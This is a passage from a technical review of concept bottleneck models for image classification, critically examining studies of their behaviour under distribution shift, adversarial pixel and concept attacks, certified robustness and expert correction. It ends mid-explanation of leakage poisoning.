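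Ignoring a covered region can also help. If a branch hides the tail, a model that infers tail colour from the body will usually be right. Raman and colleagues prove that such inference can be accurate when concepts are correlated. Suppose the model already knows some concepts perfectly, and $s$ of their values are clues to concept $j$. Each clue appears in at least a fraction $\beta$ of images, and when it appears, it gives the right value of $j$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Then some predictor that uses only those known concepts has an error of at most

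$$\epsilon \le \alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

The second term is the chance that no clue appears, if the clues occur independently. With ten clues, $\beta = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the error is at most $0.05 + 0.7^{10} \approx 0.08$, so a predictor could get 92% of values right without using the tail. This guarantee depends on $\alpha$ staying small. If the shifted data contain many birds with unusual tails and the clues are right only 70% of the time, the bound rises to 0.33. Low-level shifts that hide a concept may therefore harm such a predictor much less than concept-level shifts that break up familiar combinations.

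### SUB: changing one attribute of a bird

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tested what a model does with evidence that contradicts the species, which covering a wing can't show because it only removes evidence. The test used 38,400 generated pictures of birds, each with one attribute replaced. There were 50 pictures for each of 768 pairs of a species and a new attribute.

An image generator asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two pictures side by side, one of the blue jay and one of a bird for which the new attribute is easy to draw. Such generators start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step. The method, called Tied Diffusion Guidance, links the two processes:

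1. Both pictures start from the same noise.
2. At each step, the generator predicts the noise to remove from each picture.
3. Where the two predictions are most alike, the method replaces both with their average. Elsewhere, each picture keeps its own prediction.
4. The share of values that it averages shrinks as generation goes on, and the second picture is thrown away at the end.

The share of values averaged is $\left(\frac{t - t_{\min}}{t_{\max} - t_{\min}}\right)^{10}$ between $t_{\max}$ and $t_{\min}$, where $t$ is the time remaining and runs from 1 to 0. The method averages all values before this stage and none after it. For colours, $t_{\max} = 0.9$ and $t_{\min} = 0.2$, so only about 21% of the values are still averaged at $t = 0.8$. The pictures therefore share their broad layout, including the new attribute, and then develop separately.

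Bader and colleagues kept 33 species for which a bird classifier recognised all 20 unedited generated pictures, and 45 attributes that a question-answering model could identify reliably in CUB. They generated 500 pictures for each pair of species and attribute and discarded those in which the question-answering model did not find the new attribute. They then kept the 50 with the highest confidence scores, or dropped the pair if fewer than 50 were left. Volunteers checked 40 pictures per attribute, and the researchers removed attributes that were right less than 90% of the time, along with individual pairs that looked wrong. This left 32 attributes, 17 of which are among the 112 concepts that CBMs usually learn.

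The benchmark has two scores. $S^+$ is the percentage of pictures in which the model predicts the new attribute, and $S^-$ is the percentage in which it does not predict the removed one. A perfect predictor scores 100 on both, while a pure species lookup scores close to 0 on both. A model that always predicts "absent" scores 0 on $S^+$ and 100 on $S^-$, and random guessing scores about 50 on both. The last column of the table gives concept accuracy on ordinary CUB photographs. "Graded" labels reflect the crowdworkers' certainty.

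| Model | Concept labels | $S^+$ | $S^-$ | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | species, yes or no | 40.8 | 51.6 | 96.7 |
| Joint CBM | species, yes or no | 34.3 | 54.0 | 96.9 |
| Separate network per concept | species, yes or no | 0.4 | 100.0 | 79.4 |
| CEM | species, yes or no | 45.7 | 87.2 | 81.3 |
| Independent CBM | species, graded | 12.9 | 94.0 | 85.5 |
| Joint CBM | species, graded | 5.8 | 94.0 | 86.1 |
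| Independent CBM | photograph, yes or no | 32.8 | 73.6 | 85.3 |
| Joint CBM | photograph, yes or no | 27.1 | 67.1 | 86.0 |
| Independent CBM | photograph, graded | 11.2 | 91.6 | 82.6 |
| Joint CBM | photograph, graded | 6.1 | 92.4 | 75.8 |
| People | none | 94.0 | 96.8 | 82.5 |

Bader and colleagues stress that every CBM detected the new attribute less often than a coin flip would. This is a weak standard, because a model that rarely predicts "present" will score below 50% regardless of what it can recognize. Comparing how often a model predicts the new attribute and the removed one is more informative. The independent CBM with species-level labels predicted the new attribute in 41% of pictures and the removed one in 48%, although only the new one was present. With labels recorded for each photograph, the same kind of model predicted the new attribute slightly more often than the removed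 one, 33% against 26%.

The CEM best separated the two, at 46% against 13%. But this CEM may not be typical, because its concept accuracy on ordinary photographs was only 81.3%, barely better than always answering "absent". The CEM of Saralajew and colleagues reached 94.9%.

Bader and colleagues conclude that the models infer concepts from the predicted class, but the scores only partly support this. A model that only looked up concepts from the predicted class would score near 0 on both measures. The ordinary CBMs scored 34 to 41 on one and 52 to 54 on the other, which is closer to guessing. Using generated images is itself a distribution shift, which may have disrupted the concept predictors even where nothing had been substituted. Bader and colleagues do not report the obvious control, which is to run the same CBMs on generated birds with no attribute changed.

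It is some reassurance that people read the attributes easily and the species classifier recognised the unedited pictures, but neither fact shows that a CBM's concept predictor works normally on such pictures. Some edits also changed more than one attribute. Volunteers judged the bird faithful to its species more than half the time for 27 of the 33 species, but more than 90% of the time for only ten.

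Models that match images to text had similar trouble. Post-hoc and label-free CBMs often take their concepts from these models. For each group of attributes, such as the possible breast colours, the models chose one attribute or "none". Random choice would give 9.3 for $S^+$ and 90.7 for $S^-$.

| Model | $S^+$ | $S^-$ |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller | 39.2 | 73.1 |
| CLIP, larger | 45.5 | 73.2 |
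| SigLIP, smaller | 45.2 | 77.5 |
| SigLIP, larger | 45.7 | 81.7 |
| SigLIP2 | 40.0 | 76.6 |
| EVA-CLIP | 46.8 | 77.6 |
| People | 92.4 | 97.3 |

The models identified the new attribute far more often than chance, but they also selected the removed one in 18% to 27% of cases, two to three times the chance rate. These models were not trained on CUB's species-level labels, so those labels cannot be the only cause of the problem.

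SUB does not measure task accuracy, and the correct species for a goldfinch with a white breast is unclear. A concept predictor that recognizes the species and reports its usual concepts might keep the label "goldfinch" where one that detects the white breast would lead to another answer. In medicine, ignoring an unusual feature could be harmful. A model that always infers a narrowed joint space from bone spurs will misjudge a knee that has spurs but no narrowing, and the osteoarthritis grade may depend on whether the space is narrowed.

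To tell whether a failure comes from the labels or the model, researchers need data that let them vary each separately. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) provides synthetic benchmarks for this, in which researchers can control the choice of concepts and the quality of the annotations.

### Swapping concept predictors between models

If two concept predictors both detect "black wing" correctly, each should work with the other's label predictor. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained five joint CBMs on CUB from different random starting points and tested each concept predictor with the label predictors of the other four. Accuracy was 70.7% for the original pairs and 70.2% for the 20 mismatched ones.

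Scrambling the order of the true concept values reduced the label predictors' accuracy from nearly 100% to 0.5%, which is chance for 200 species. This shows that the label predictors used which concepts were present, not just how many.

On a simpler task, where models sorted drawings into five classes by shape and colour, the swap did expose leakage when the weight $\lambda$ on the concept labels was low.

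| $\lambda$ | Original pairs | Mismatched pairs | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| 0.1 | 100.0 | 26.1 | 56.6 |
| 0.01 | 99.6 | 20.5 | 51.6 |

At low $\lambda$, each model encoded the classes in its own way, which only its own label predictor could decode. Training one concept predictor with five label predictors at once, each given a random subset of the concept values, raised the mismatched accuracy at $\lambda = 0.1$ from 26.1% to 48.6%.

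Passing this test on CUB is weak evidence that the predictors use the wings in an image. Two predictors that only identified the species and returned its stored concept values would be perfectly interchangeable, so predictors can pass this test and still score poorly on SUB. The test is still useful under shift, because if the concept values have a shared meaning, a hospital with a new scanner could retrain only the concept predictor and keep the label predictor.

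Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also used disagreement among the five concept predictors to warn of errors. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black tropical bird, the predicted probabilities of grey legs were 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, and the model wrongly answered "shiny cowbird". Across the test set, the uncertainty that such disagreements caused in the label had a rank correlation of −0.46 with correctness. However, the test set contained only ordinary photographs, and this method misses errors that all the predictors share, as when five lookups could all predict that the white-breasted goldfinch is yellow.

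### Random concepts and borrowed concepts

High task accuracy in a post-hoc CBM is no evidence that its concepts mean anything. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* replaces the concept directions with random ones and trains only the label predictor. On CIFAR-100, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck as the number of random directions grew. Post-hoc and label-free CBMs with the same number of named concepts were only marginally more accurate.

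The reason is that enough random measurements of a feature vector determine the vector. Suppose the network's features $a$ always lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace, so that $a = Uz$ for a fixed matrix $U$ and $m$ numbers $z$. Random directions $P$ give the "concept" scores $c = Pa = PUz$. If there are at least $m$ directions, the label predictor can recover the features exactly, with

$$a = U(PU)^{+}c,$$

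where $^{+}$ denotes the pseudoinverse. It can then classify as if the bottleneck were not there. With 512 features that really vary in only 50 dimensions, 50 random directions are enough. Under a shift, such a model inherits the weaknesses of the original features, because the bottleneck filters nothing out.

Named concepts can also lose their meaning when a developer learns them from one set of images and uses them on another. The same paper bounds the resulting error for a covariate shift, in which the images change but the rule that says which images show the concept does not:

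$$J_{\text{task}} \;\le\; J_{\text{aux}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat{d} + \Omega + \lambda_{\text{ideal}}.$$

$J_{\text{task}}$ is the average absolute error of the concept predictions on the images the model will be used on, and $J_{\text{aux}}$ is the same error on the images used to teach it the concepts. $\Omega$ accounts for the limited number of samples. $\lambda_{\text{ideal}}$ is the lowest combined error that a single concept predictor could achieve on both sets. The paper treats $\lambda_{\text{ideal}}$ as negligible under covariate shift, but this also requires that one linear predictor can fit both sets.

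A developer estimates the divergence $\hat{d}$ by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart and computing $2(1 - 2\epsilon)$ from its error rate $\epsilon$. If the classifier can only guess, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and the divergence is zero. If it is wrong 10% of the time, the divergence is 1.6, which adds 0.8 to the bound. Since a concept probability can be off by at most 1, a bound that high guarantees almost nothing. The estimate works better for ranking possible sources of concept images. Its correlation with the measured change in concept error was above 0.9 on synthetic shapes and above 0.85 between CUB and Broden, a collection of images with labeled concepts. Computing the estimate also requires no concept labels from the new images.

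The bound limits concept error but not label error, and the two can differ widely. In one experiment, a post-hoc CBM learned the concepts of colour, shape and texture from abstract patterns and then sorted pictures of single objects into 36 classes. Its concept accuracy was 98% on the patterns and 77% on the objects. A label predictor trained on the resulting concept scores still classified every object correctly, while a fixed rule that would be perfect with the true concepts got only 21% right.

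Label-free methods showed the same pattern on these objects. With concept labels from an object detector, the trained label predictor was again right every time, but the fixed rule scored 4%, barely above chance. When a quarter of the concept labels were wrong at random, the fixed rule still scored 98%, because the errors averaged out in training. Consistent errors do not average out. If a labeling model reports "boat" whenever it detects water, the concept predictor learns to detect water. The label predictor can still be accurate as long as boats and water appear together, so its accuracy does not indicate how it will perform on a photograph of a boat in a car park.

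## Adversarial perturbations of inputs and concepts

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that someone computes to make a particular model fail, whereas a noisy camera or a new scanner changes images in ways that don't depend on the model. The attacker usually limits how much any pixel can change so that people won't notice. These attacks measure worst-case performance, so a model that fails under attack may still perform well under ordinary noise of the same size.

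An adversarial attack on a CBM can target the label or the concepts. If $\tilde{x}$ is the altered version of image $x$, an attack on the label succeeds when $f(g(\tilde{x})) \neq f(g(x))$, and it lowers task accuracy. An attack on the concepts succeeds when $g(\tilde{x})$ contains different concepts from $g(x)$ while the label stays the same. Task accuracy then doesn't change, but the explanation for the label is wrong. Some of the apparent disagreement about whether bottlenecks resist attacks comes from comparing studies of label attacks with studies of concept attacks.

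### Changing the concepts and keeping the label

The first systematic study of attacks on CBMs was of the second kind. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, counted a concept as present if its predicted probability was at least 0.5. Let $P$ be the concepts that the model predicts as present in the original image and $A$ the ones it predicts as absent. They defined three goals for an attacker, who must stay within the pixel limit and keep the predicted label the same:

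- Concept erasure makes present concepts disappear. It maximises the number of concepts in $P$ for which $g_j(\tilde{x}) < 0.5$.
- Concept introduction makes absent concepts appear. It maximises the number of concepts in $A$ for which $g_j(\tilde{x}) \ge 0.5$.
- Concept confounding does both at once and maximises the sum of the two counts.

In their medical example, a perturbed X-ray makes the model predict a large bone spur on the thigh bone without changing the arthritis grade. A doctor who trusted the concepts might prescribe drugs or even surgery for a spur that does not exist.

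The predicted label can stay the same after such changes because these models pass logits to the label predictor, and a concept is erased once its logit falls below 0. Suppose "black wing" has a logit of 0.3, its weight is 2 higher for "raven" than for "crow", and "raven" leads by 4 points. Moving the logit to −0.3 erases the concept but cuts the lead by only 1.2 points. Changes in other concepts can offset that loss.

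Sinha and colleagues tested 500 images from each of three datasets: CUB, the OAI knee X-rays, and handwritten digits with 12 simple concepts. They skipped images that the model mislabeled or whose concepts it already predicted poorly. For erasure, they attacked the concepts present in each image one at a time. The table shows the percentage of these attacks that succeeded, next to the models' errors on clean images. On OAI, where concepts are grades, an attack succeeded if it moved the value by more than 2.

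| Training | Digits, erased | CUB, erased | OAI, erased | CUB, clean task error | OAI, clean task error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67 | 66 | 62 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Sequential | 44 | 56 | 54 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Hybrid | 51 | 59 | 54 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Robust, joint | 22 | 32 | 5 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Robust, hybrid | 18 | 23 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

("Hybrid" training fits only the concept predictor for the first half of training and then the whole model.)

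On CUB, erasure succeeded for 66% of the targeted concepts in joint models and 56% in sequential ones. A comparison attack that ignored the concept scores erased only 1%, so small changes to a photograph do not usually remove concepts unless they are designed to. Introduction added about one new concept for every three the joint model originally predicted as present, and kept 92% of the original ones. Confounding left little overlap between the concept lists before and after the attack, and for the joint model the two lists shared only 20% of the concepts that appeared on either.

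Sinha and colleagues conclude that joint training makes concepts easier to attack, probably because it ties them to features that merely help predict the label. The erasure results support this on all three datasets, but the confounding results on the X-rays do not, because confounding moved concept values by an average of 1.06 in the sequential model and 0.57 in the joint one.

None of these figures is a loss of accuracy, because the tested images had correct labels and the attacks had to leave those labels unchanged. The results show that someone can falsify the concepts without changing the label, which matters most to people who read the concepts for their own sake. It is less clear how hard the falsified images are to notice, because the pixel limits were 0.2 for CUB, 30 for the digits and 10 for the X-rays, which cannot all be on the 0-to-1 brightness scale that the paper's definitions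 use.

### Training on attacked images

The robust models in the table come from a defence called robust concept learning. It is a form of adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images as well as ordinary ones. An inner step alters each training image, within the pixel limit, so that the concept predictions become as wrong as possible. An outer step then adjusts the model to reduce

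$$L_Y + \lambda L_C + \alpha L_{\text{adv}},$$

where $L_Y$ and $L_C$ are the usual label and concept losses and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the concept loss on the altered image. Sinha and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.

With hybrid training, the defence reduced the success rate of erasure from 59% to 23% on CUB and from 54% to 1% on OAI. It still helped when the CUB perturbation limit doubled to 0.4, with erasure succeeding for 31% of concepts in the robust model and 99% in the ordinary joint model. On OAI, confounding changed the robust model's concept values by only 0.002 on average. The concept error on clean X-rays did not rise, so the concept predictor was still responding to the image. But the attacks used in training and testing search for harmful changes in much the same way, so a different kind of attack might do better.

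The defence lowered accuracy on ordinary images. On CUB, the robust hybrid model mislabeled 7 more birds in every hundred than the ordinary one, and its concept error was 0.18 rather than 0.11. Sinha and colleagues call the errors with and without the defence similar, which is fair for the digits but not for CUB. They did not test whether the defence also helps with noise or a new scanner, so a hospital that expects no attacks would lose accuracy for protection it may not need.

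### Changing the label

Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, attacked the label prediction instead. They compared a standard network with a joint and a sequential CBM on CUB and on the same kind of digit images. All three models had the same layers and differed only in training. The attacker knew every weight and changed the pixels, within a limit $\epsilon$, in the direction that increased the label error.

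On CUB, the standard network was the most accurate on clean photographs and under the weakest attacks, with $\epsilon$ between 0.0005 and 0.001. Under stronger attacks, the sequential CBM was the most accurate. At $\epsilon = 0.005$, its accuracy was 10.7 percentage points above the standard network's and 9.0 points above the joint CBM's. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.005 is slightly more than one of the 256 brightness steps in a digital photograph. On the digits, the sequential CBM led once $\epsilon$ passed 0.1, but by smaller margins of 3.7 points over the standard network and 2.2 over the joint CBM.

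This doesn't contradict the erasure results, because a model may have fragile concepts and a fairly stable label if a perturbation changes many concepts without changing the label. The two studies also agree that sequential models generally resist attack better than joint ones. Rasheed and colleagues suggest a similar reason, namely that joint training can pass fragile image features to the label predictor.

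The advantage disappeared after adversarial training, in which the models train on attacked images. On CUB, the standard network then beat both CBMs by about 9%, and it also did better against attack strengths not used in training and against two other attack methods. On the digits, the best model varied with the attack method. If only label accuracy under attack matters, an adversarially trained standard network is therefore the better choice, at least on birds.

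It is still unclear why an untrained bottleneck should help. Rasheed and colleagues argue that the concepts filter out irrelevant variation, which makes the predicted label less sensitive to small changes in the image. They measure this sensitivity by the size of the gradient $\nabla_x f(g(x))$, which by the chain rule is a product of the gradients of the model's two parts, $f$ and $g$. But their standard network has the same two parts, so the chain rule gives no reason to expect the bottleneck to be less sensitive. They also measure the information that the bottleneck discards as $H(Y \mid X, C) - H(Y \mid X)$, where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the label. This difference is zero for every CBM, because the model computes $C$ from $X$.

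The claim depends on the experiments, which only partly support the filtering idea. When Rasheed and colleagues added more concepts to the digits, such as closed loops and crossing lines, the joint model's accuracy under attack rose and fell without a steady trend.

### Perturbing the picture or its meaning

Zhang and colleagues argue that studies disagree because the answer depends on what the attacker changes and how one measures the damage. They compared two kinds of perturbation, using the bird generator from their tests of concept sensitivity. In latent space, they added noise to the generator's internal code, which changed the image smoothly. In concept space, they switched some of the generator's 15 named concepts before it generated the image.

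One study compared a standard network with a post-hoc CBM built on the same kind of network, using only pictures to which both models gave the same label. The flip rate is the percentage of pictures whose label changes after a random perturbation.

| Random perturbation on CUB | Standard network | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Latent noise, size 0.05 | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| Latent noise, size 0.3 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
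| Latent noise, size 0.8 | 92.6 | 93.2 |
| 1 concept switched | 42.7 | 45.0 |
| 5 concepts switched | 77.7 | 80.1 |
| 10 concepts switched | 90.0 | 90.4 |

The CBM's label changed more often at all nine strengths tested, but the differences were small. After correction for nine comparisons, only the difference at five switched concepts remained statistically significant ($p = 0.032$). This p-value somewhat overstates the evidence, because it is based on five random subsets of 200 pictures that could overlap. On RIVAL-10, a set of photographs in ten everyday classes with 18 concepts, latent noise almost never changed either model's label, and switching ten concepts changed about 6% of labels for both. The ten classes are so easy to tell apart that the test was unlikely to show a difference between the models.

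Random perturbations may miss the harmful ones, so Zhang and colleagues also computed certificates. A certificate guarantees that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the label. They used randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly perturbed copies of an input and returns the most common label. Suppose the latent noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the winning label gets a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up gets $p_B$. Then no latent change smaller than

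$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and vote shares of 80% and 20%, the guaranteed radius is $0.05 \times (0.84 + 0.84) = 0.084$. In practice, the shares come from 1,000 samples, so the method uses cautious estimates of them, and the guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

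In concept space, each concept in each copy is switched with probability $\rho$, and the certificate gives the number of further switches that cannot change the winner of the vote. At $\rho = 0.1$, a concept keeps its original value in 90% of the copies, but in only 10% if an attacker switches it. The test is demanding because the winner must stay the same even if the label depends on that concept. When a single rival gets all the other votes, a guarantee against one switch requires the winner to have more than 94.4% of the votes.

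The certificates showed no clear advantage for the bottleneck. With $\sigma = 0.1$ on CUB, the smoothed standard network kept the reference label for 81.7% of images, with an average radius of 0.103, while the smoothed CBM kept it for 77.2%, with an average radius of 0.092. In concept space, both models were guaranteed to withstand fewer than 0.01 concept switches on average on CUB, which is practically no guarantee. On RIVAL-10, both could withstand about three switches at $\rho = 0.2$.

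The bottleneck did have an advantage when Zhang and colleagues searched for harmful perturbations. This table gives the percentage of generated birds that kept their label under attack.

| Attack on CUB | Standard network | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Latent space, strength 0.01 | 29.5 | 37.5 |
| Latent space, strength 0.03 | 8.0 | 23.5 |
| Concept space, strength 0.01 | 72.0 | 60.5 |
| Concept space, strength 0.03 | 44.0 | 41.0 |

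The CBM resisted latent-space attacks better and concept-space attacks worse. Zhang and colleagues use this result to reconcile the earlier studies, arguing that a bottleneck can damp changes in the picture's general appearance but also give an attacker a new route through the concepts. At the higher attack strength, the latent-space difference is large, but the concept-space difference is only 3 points. That is about six pictures if the test used 200, as the rounding of the figures suggests.

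Smoothing made both models more resistant to attack, and the CBM stayed ahead in latent space, with 33.5% against 16.5% at the higher attack strength. This seems to conflict with the certificates, which were slightly better for the standard network. The attack strengths and the certified radii are probably in different units, because attacks of strength 0.01 succeeded far more often than average radii of 0.02 and above would seem to allow.

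This is at best a suggestive explanation of the earlier results. Unlike the attacks in both earlier studies, neither attack changes pixels directly. The concept-space attack also does not try to preserve the label, so the correct label may change when the bird does. The models were post-hoc CBMs with frozen image networks, not joint or sequential ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that results on generated images may not carry over to real photographs and that their tests do not replace pixel attacks.

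They also conclude that bottlenecks are particularly useful when classes resemble each other. When they added ten similar classes to RIVAL-10, latent noise of size 0.3 changed 6.1% of the CBM's labels and 8.0% of the standard network's. But with a different image network, DenseNet-161, the noise changed more of the CBM's labels (10.0%) than the standard network's (6.7%). The results on CUB, which has 200 similar species, don't fit the conclusion either. The choice of image network seems to matter at least as much as the similarity of the classes.

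### How far the concepts must move

Other recent work asks how much the concept values must change before the label does. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, derives the answer for a linear label predictor. If species $y$ has the highest score $s_y$ and species $t$ has score $s_t$, the smallest change in the concept values that closes the gap has length

$$\lVert \delta \rVert = \frac{s_y - s_t}{\lVert w_y - w_t \rVert},$$

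where $w_y$ and $w_t$ are the two species' weights. If "raven" leads "crow" by 1 point and the weight vectors are 2 apart, a change of length 0.5 is enough. A longer distance in concept space does not translate directly into a larger change in the pixels, because a very sensitive concept predictor can turn a tiny change in the image into a large change in the concepts.

Sridhar trained CBMs on 15 CUB species with 312 concepts and added a penalty for short distances. Without the penalty, accuracy was 72.2% and the average distance was 0.46. A moderate penalty raised the distance to 14.3 and lowered accuracy to 70.2%. The abstract pairs this small loss of accuracy with a distance of over 4,200, but that distance came from a stronger penalty, which lowered accuracy to 61.6%.

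A bigger problem is that the reported figure of 4,200 cannot be the smallest change in concept values that an attacker needs. Each of the 312 values lies between 0 and 1, so two sets of values can be at most $\sqrt{312} \approx 17.7$ apart. A model that labels 61.6% of birds from 15 species correctly must give different labels to different birds. An attacker can therefore change a bird's label by replacing its concept values with those of a bird that the model labels differently, which never requires a change larger than 17.7.

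The idea behind the defence also conflicts with expert correction. Experts and attackers both change the label by changing concept values, so a label that withstands a large change in the concepts may also withstand an expert's correction. Sridhar measured how well the label withstands changes in the concepts, but not whether experts can still correct it.

Another defence tolerates a few wrong concepts while still using concepts to predict the label. In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, Chen and Zhao (2025) study models that predict attributes such as colour and shape, then predict the label using a probability model of how attributes and labels go together. They prove that an attack can shift the label probabilities by no more than the sum of its shifts to the attributes, assuming the attributes are independent given the image. If an attack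 shifts each of four attributes by at most 0.05, the label probabilities move by at most 0.2. With the same shift to each of 28 attributes, the number of concept groups in CUB, the bound would be 1.4, which guarantees nothing because a probability cannot change by more than 1.

Their improved version works like an error-correcting code. A no-entry sign is red and round and has a slash. If an attack makes the model see blue instead of red, the combination of a blue circle and a slash may match no known sign, but it is still closest to "no entry". The method counts such near misses in favour of the nearest class. If any two classes differ in at least $d$ attributes, it can absorb

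$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{d-1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

wrong ones. Signs that differ in at least three attributes leave room for one error. If a raven and a crow differ only in size, then $d = 1$ and there is no room for any.

Chen and Zhao report that this version was more robust than earlier CBMs under three types of attack and remained accurate on clean images, although their theory implies some trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. The attacks targeted the attributes rather than the label. An attacker who targeted the label might find combinations of attribute errors that reduce label accuracy more.

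Some attacks leave the test image unchanged. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes concept-level backdoors, in which an attacker plants a trigger, a set of concept values that later leads the model to predict a label the attacker chose. One proposed defence takes a majority vote among simpler classifiers. *Birds look like cars* (2025) considers a manipulation that can fool prototype networks, which compare parts of an image with learned examples. It argues that ordinary CBMs resist this manipulation because they train on labelled concepts, and that an attacker would need to target concept embeddings or automatically generated concepts instead.

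### Correction under attack

No published study appears to have tested whether an expert can restore a CBM's accuracy during an attack by correcting its concepts. In theory, correcting every concept should remove the effect of a pixel attack in a strict bottleneck, as it does with noise, but not necessarily in a model with a bypass. The nearest experiment, in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026), used heavy random noise instead of an attack. Some models could not recover their accuracy even with the true value of every concept, and the problem was worst in a model whose label rule could vary freely with the image.

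An attack could be harder for an expert to correct than noise of the same size. Experts usually have time to check only a few concepts, and a common approach is to ask them about the ones the model is least sure of. An attacker can make the model confident in a wrong concept prediction, so that the expert isn't asked about it. An attacker who knows which concepts the expert is likely to check could also leave those alone and falsify the rest.

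## Simulated expert correction on shifted inputs

A CEM trained on the 22-concept version of CUB labels 74.4% of clean photographs correctly. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues corrupted 5% of the colour values in each photograph, its accuracy fell to 24.1%, and at 10% it fell to 6.8%. People can usually still recognise a bird through this noise, so an expert should be able to correct the concepts the model gets wrong. Their 2025 study was, to their knowledge, the first to test whether such corrections restore the accuracy lost to a shift.

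### The design

They trained the model families described earlier on clean images and tested them on clean images and noisy copies. An oracle corrected randomly chosen groups of concepts, and they recorded task accuracy as the share of corrected groups rose from none to all. They trained each model three times and chose its settings by its accuracy on clean images, averaged over all amounts of correction, so no model was tuned for noise.

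The main tests use salt-and-pepper noise, which sets scattered colour values to their maximum or to zero. The default noise level is 10% in both the main text and the appendix. The 24.1% above comes from a separate test of weaker and stronger noise. One figure gives the level as a percentage of pixels, but the appendix defines it as a percentage of colour values, and each pixel has three. At 10%, about a quarter of the pixels in a photograph have at least one wrong value, and at 5% about a seventh do.

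Besides CUB and AwA2, the study used CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of face photographs. Each CelebA label encodes eight yes-or-no attributes, but only six of them serve as concepts, so even perfect concept values leave four possible labels.

### Accuracy after correcting every concept

The table gives task accuracy in per cent after the oracle has corrected every concept, first on clean images and then on noisy ones. The last row is for a separate classifier that receives only the true concepts as input.

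| Model | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | CelebA, 6 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict CBM (joint) | 98.0 / 98.0 | 79.6 / 79.6 | 99.5 / 99.5 | 40.2 / 40.2 |
| ProbCBM | 100 / 100 | 87.8 / 87.8 | 100 / 100 | 63.0 / 63.0 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 83.5 / 83.8 | 29.3 / 29.2 | 99.4 / 99.4 | 34.2 / 34.2 |
| Post-hoc CBM, residual | 88.1 / 50.3 | 77.2 / 18.4 | 99.7 / 99.4 | 27.9 / 14.0 |
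| Hybrid CBM | 98.1 / 93.3 | 87.5 / 24.3 | 99.5 / 99.3 | 36.4 / 10.9 |
| CEM | 98.8 / 96.1 | 92.1 / 44.6 | 98.9 / 44.8 | 54.8 / 11.8 |
| IntCEM | 99.9 / 99.7 | 96.1 / 78.0 | 99.6 / 64.7 | 68.8 / 33.2 |
| Concepts only | 100 | 87.6 | 100 | 54.8 |

After full correction, the strict CBM, the ProbCBM and the plain post-hoc CBM reach the same accuracy on noisy images as on clean ones, apart from tiny differences in the post-hoc CBM. On the 112-concept version of CUB, noise had reduced the strict CBM's accuracy to 14.4%, and full correction raised it to 98.0%. The clean and noisy accuracies match by design, because full correction replaces everything the label predictor receives with constants.

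After full correction, models with a bypass are mostly less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, but the gap varies widely. The CEM lost less than 3 points on CUB with all 112 concepts and 47 points with only 22. The hybrid CBM and the residual post-hoc CBM lost almost nothing on AwA2 with 85 concepts. With nine concepts, the hybrid CBM fell from 92.4% to 28.6%, and the residual post-hoc CBM fell from 97.0% to 76.0%.

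A bypass therefore doesn't always prevent recovery. It tends to do the most damage when the concept set is incomplete, probably because the label predictor then relies more on the bypass. The hybrid CBM, for instance, adds 50 values to the bottleneck, alongside 85 concept values in the complete version of AwA2 but only nine in the incomplete version. This explanation doesn't fit the CEM's poor result on the complete version of AwA2, and it is unclear why the CEM did so much better on the complete version of CUB.

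### Equal end points can still be low

The plain post-hoc CBM recovered from noise, but correction made it less accurate on clean photographs. With 22 concepts, its accuracy on clean CUB photographs fell from 48.9% before any correction to 29.3% after full correction. On the incomplete versions of CUB and AwA2, strict CBMs that pass logits also became less accurate as the oracle corrected more concepts. In both kinds of model, a correction sets a score to its 5th or 95th percentile, the rule that Almudévar and colleagues criticised.

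Even the strict CBM that passes probabilities fell from 76.3% to 69.6% after correction on clean AwA2 images with nine concepts. Correction removes leaked information, which may explain part of the fall. But the concepts-only classifier reached 76.4% from the same nine concepts, so their true values contain enough information to do better than 69.6%.

The label predictor's simplicity isn't the obstacle either, because a linear layer can give every distinct concept profile its own label by scoring each label on how many of its typical concept values match the ones it receives. More likely, the label predictor had adapted to the usual errors in the predicted concepts, so true values are unfamiliar inputs. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on a CBM that judges how brain tumours respond to treatment, calls this a known failure mode.

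### How leakage poisoning works

The CEM's shortfall on noisy images has a different cause, leakage poisoning. Consider the concept "black wing" in a photograph of a raven.

1. From the clean photograph, the CEM computes a "present" vector and an "absent" vector, and predicts that the concept is present with a probability of, say, 0.95. The label predictor receives a mixture that is almost entirely the "present" vector. During training, it has learned to use other details in that vector too, such as signs of the bird's size, if no concept covers them.
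2. Noise changes the image features. The predicted probability moves towards 0.5, and both vectors change as well.
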